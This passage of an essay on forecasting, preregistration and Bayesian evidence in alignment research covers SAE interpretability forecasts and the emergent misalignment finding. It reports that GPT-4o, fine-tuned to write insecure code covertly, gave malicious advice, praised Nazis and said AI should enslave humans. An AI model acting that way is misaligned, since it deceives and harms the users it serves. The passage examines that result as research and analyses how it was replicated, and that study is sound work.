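Casper had to use judgment to decide which forecasts had come true. Casper counted Anthropic's experiments with safety-relevant features toward the successful forecast that the paper would show, as a proof of concept, that SAEs could do a useful type of task. Casper did not count them toward the unsuccessful forecast that the researchers would find and remove a harmful behavior in a way that could compete with other methods. When a reader asked whether steering with features was a practical task, Casper replied that the researchers had not fixed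 the list of changes beforehand or compared SAEs with other ways of making those changes. Casper admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because SAEs need so much computing power before anyone can use them.

The forecasts were about a paper, so they are only indirect evidence about SAEs. Anthropic may have left out a comparison because SAEs lost it, because nobody ran it, or because the team cared more about whether SAEs would work on a large model at all. One commenter pointed out that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments, but not that comparison. Suppose a paper like this had a 30 percent chance of including a winning comparison if SAEs were competitive, and a 2 percent chance if they weren't. The absence of a winning comparison would then be only 1.4 times as likely if SAEs weren't competitive as if they were. Casper did not conclude that SAE research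 was misguided, and had listed six possible uses for it. The AxBench result eight months later was much stronger evidence because it came from a direct comparison.

Nate Soares, who moderated the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, had earlier made forecasts with a similar limitation. In 2016 a funder asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess papers by MIRI, where Soares worked. Soares (2016) published the results of the reviews along with predictions he had emailed to the funder about how the process would go. Because the funder had a copy, Soares could not have quietly changed the predictions. But correct predictions would mainly have shown that Soares understood the reviewers, who could still have been wrong about the research.

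### A result that experts did not expect

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model gave malicious advice, praised Nazis and said that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that they discovered it by accident. In an earlier project, the team had asked models trained on insecure code whether they were aligned with human values. The models rated themselves poorly, so the team tested whether they were in fact misaligned.

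*Emergent Misalignment* was preceded by a survey of researchers who didn't know its results. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 round-up of reactions to the paper, the survey mixed the real results into a long list of other plausible ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This design prevents people from claiming afterward that they knew all along, as many did on social media once the paper was out. But the survey was small and asked about surprise rather than probability.

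A survey like this helps estimate how probable a result is if a theory is false. Suppose emergent misalignment had been 60 percent likely under a theory, and experts who rejected the theory had given it a 5 percent chance. The result would then have favored the theory by 12 to 1. If those experts had given it a 50 percent chance, the ratio would have been only 1.2 to 1.

Nobody seems to have earned that credit. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the result, and Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome". One commentator, Colin Fraser, had correctly predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others unpredictably, but this was too vague to earn much credit. If he had been 80 percent sure of it and thought twenty kinds of change equally likely, he would have given the one that occurred a 4 percent chance,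 no better than the experts' 5 percent.

Evans and Fraser offered explanations afterward. Evans suggests that a generally malicious character fits the training examples more naturally than one who is kind about everything except code. Fraser suggested that the new training had reversed what OpenAI taught the model about good behavior, and proposed trying the experiment on a model without such training. The round-up also reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 gave an 85 percent chance that the effect would appear in a base model. Evans (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk that April, that the effect did appear in models not yet trained on human preferences.

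That counts against the strict version of Fraser's explanation, but a weaker version may be right, in which teaching a model good behavior strengthens the effect without being necessary for it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, compared training on insecure code with training on secure code, using a ten-point scale of alignment. In two runs with DeepSeek-V3.1, insecure code lowered the score by 3.1 and 4.4 points more than secure code did. For the base version, the differences were 1.3 and 2.3, and only the second was statistically significant.

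A commentator known as Janus, who had not read the paper, forecast that stronger models would show stronger effects. The original experiments had already suggested this, so part of the forecast was a prediction only in the sense that Janus hadn't used the result. Schreiber and Goldstein later found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the strength of the effect. Only 2 of their 12 open models showed the effect in both training runs, and each of those 2 had more than 200 billion parameters.

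Surprise is also a reason to doubt the result itself. Suppose a study would report an effect 90 percent of the time if it is real and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. After one such report, a reader who had given the effect a 5 percent chance of being real should think it about 49 percent likely, while a reader who had started at 50 percent should reach 95 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, so it is not merely a mistake, but the original figures partly reflected the choice of questions. The model gave misaligned answers 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that the original team had preregistered, compared with 20 percent on eight questions that the team picked afterward for their interesting answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that the models' apparent recovery after a few good examples was mostly due to differences in answer length.

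### Alignment experiments with a plan on record

Preregistration is much newer in alignment than in medicine and psychology, but several studies from 2026 have used it. It is most informative when a plan goes wrong, as in *HiPACE* (2026), which studies feature absorption, a fault in which a specific SAE feature takes over part of the role of a more general one. The preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, but the researchers had forecast a negative one. They traced this to the number of concepts in each family and used part of their data to devise a new measure. They left the failed forecast on record as a falsification of the old measure. Their explanation of the failure was an accommodation, but they then tested the new measure on the remaining families, which had played no part in its design, and they fixed the procedure before scoring any of them.

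A plan can also stop researchers from presenting a weak result as a success. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how models handle intermediate steps in a calculation, one preregistered test required a gain of at least 8.25 percentage points. The gain was 6.4, so the paper lists the result as unclear. The paper also labels which analyses the researchers planned before the run and which they added later.

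It also matters who holds the record of a forecast. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports four studies of safety instructions in groups of AI agents. The researchers registered three of them on a public website and described the other as exploratory. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses "pre-registered" for files that the researchers dated and stored themselves. One file forecast a transition at 0.435 ± 0.03. The paper discloses how the files were kept, but outsiders can't tell from such files whether a team also wrote and discarded other forecasts.

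Even a public record doesn't prove that nobody ran the experiment first. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that extra runs with AI agents are cheap, so researchers can try many versions without anyone noticing. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a test on a model that doesn't exist yet, and a rule for choosing that model when companies release new ones. Omar could do this with his length explanation by forecasting that a probe trained by the same recipe on the next suitable model will fail on long replies and recover on shortened ones. He couldn't have tried the test privately because the model wouldn't exist yet, and the rule would stop him from picking whichever new model suited him.

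AI agents that run experiments can also search for favorable results. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an agent that looks for unusual behavior in other models. The agent must choose a statistical test before it sends its first question about a hypothesis, and use the same test whenever it returns to that hypothesis.

### Potts and the outsiders

Outsiders may make a correct criticism early and still get little credit for it. In the notes to the joke song about SAEs, Christopher Potts complained that most negative evaluations of SAEs had little effect until influential insiders began to criticize SAEs too. Opinion then turned abruptly against SAEs, which he thought was as irrational as the earlier enthusiasm. He dates the dominance of SAEs in the field from May 2024 to March 2025, when the Google DeepMind team published its disappointing results.

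Potts worked on AxBench and so has a stake in the complaint, but also objected early, writing in August 2024 that researchers were converging on SAEs prematurely, without a record of empirical successes to justify it. Potts was judging the existing evidence rather than making a forecast, so the objection can't earn the kind of credit that Casper's list can.

Readers had some reason to give more weight to insiders' criticism of SAEs, because people who prefer a rival method may criticize SAEs whether or not they work. If those people would criticize SAEs 80 percent of the time when SAEs are poor and 40 percent of the time when they are good, their criticism only doubles the odds that SAEs are poor. If the figures for insiders are 30 percent and 3 percent, their criticism multiplies those odds by ten.

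That reasoning applies much less to experiments that readers can check than to opinions. Skeptical readers could have looked for faults in the AxBench comparison in January 2025, without waiting two months for a team that liked SAEs to report a failure of its own.
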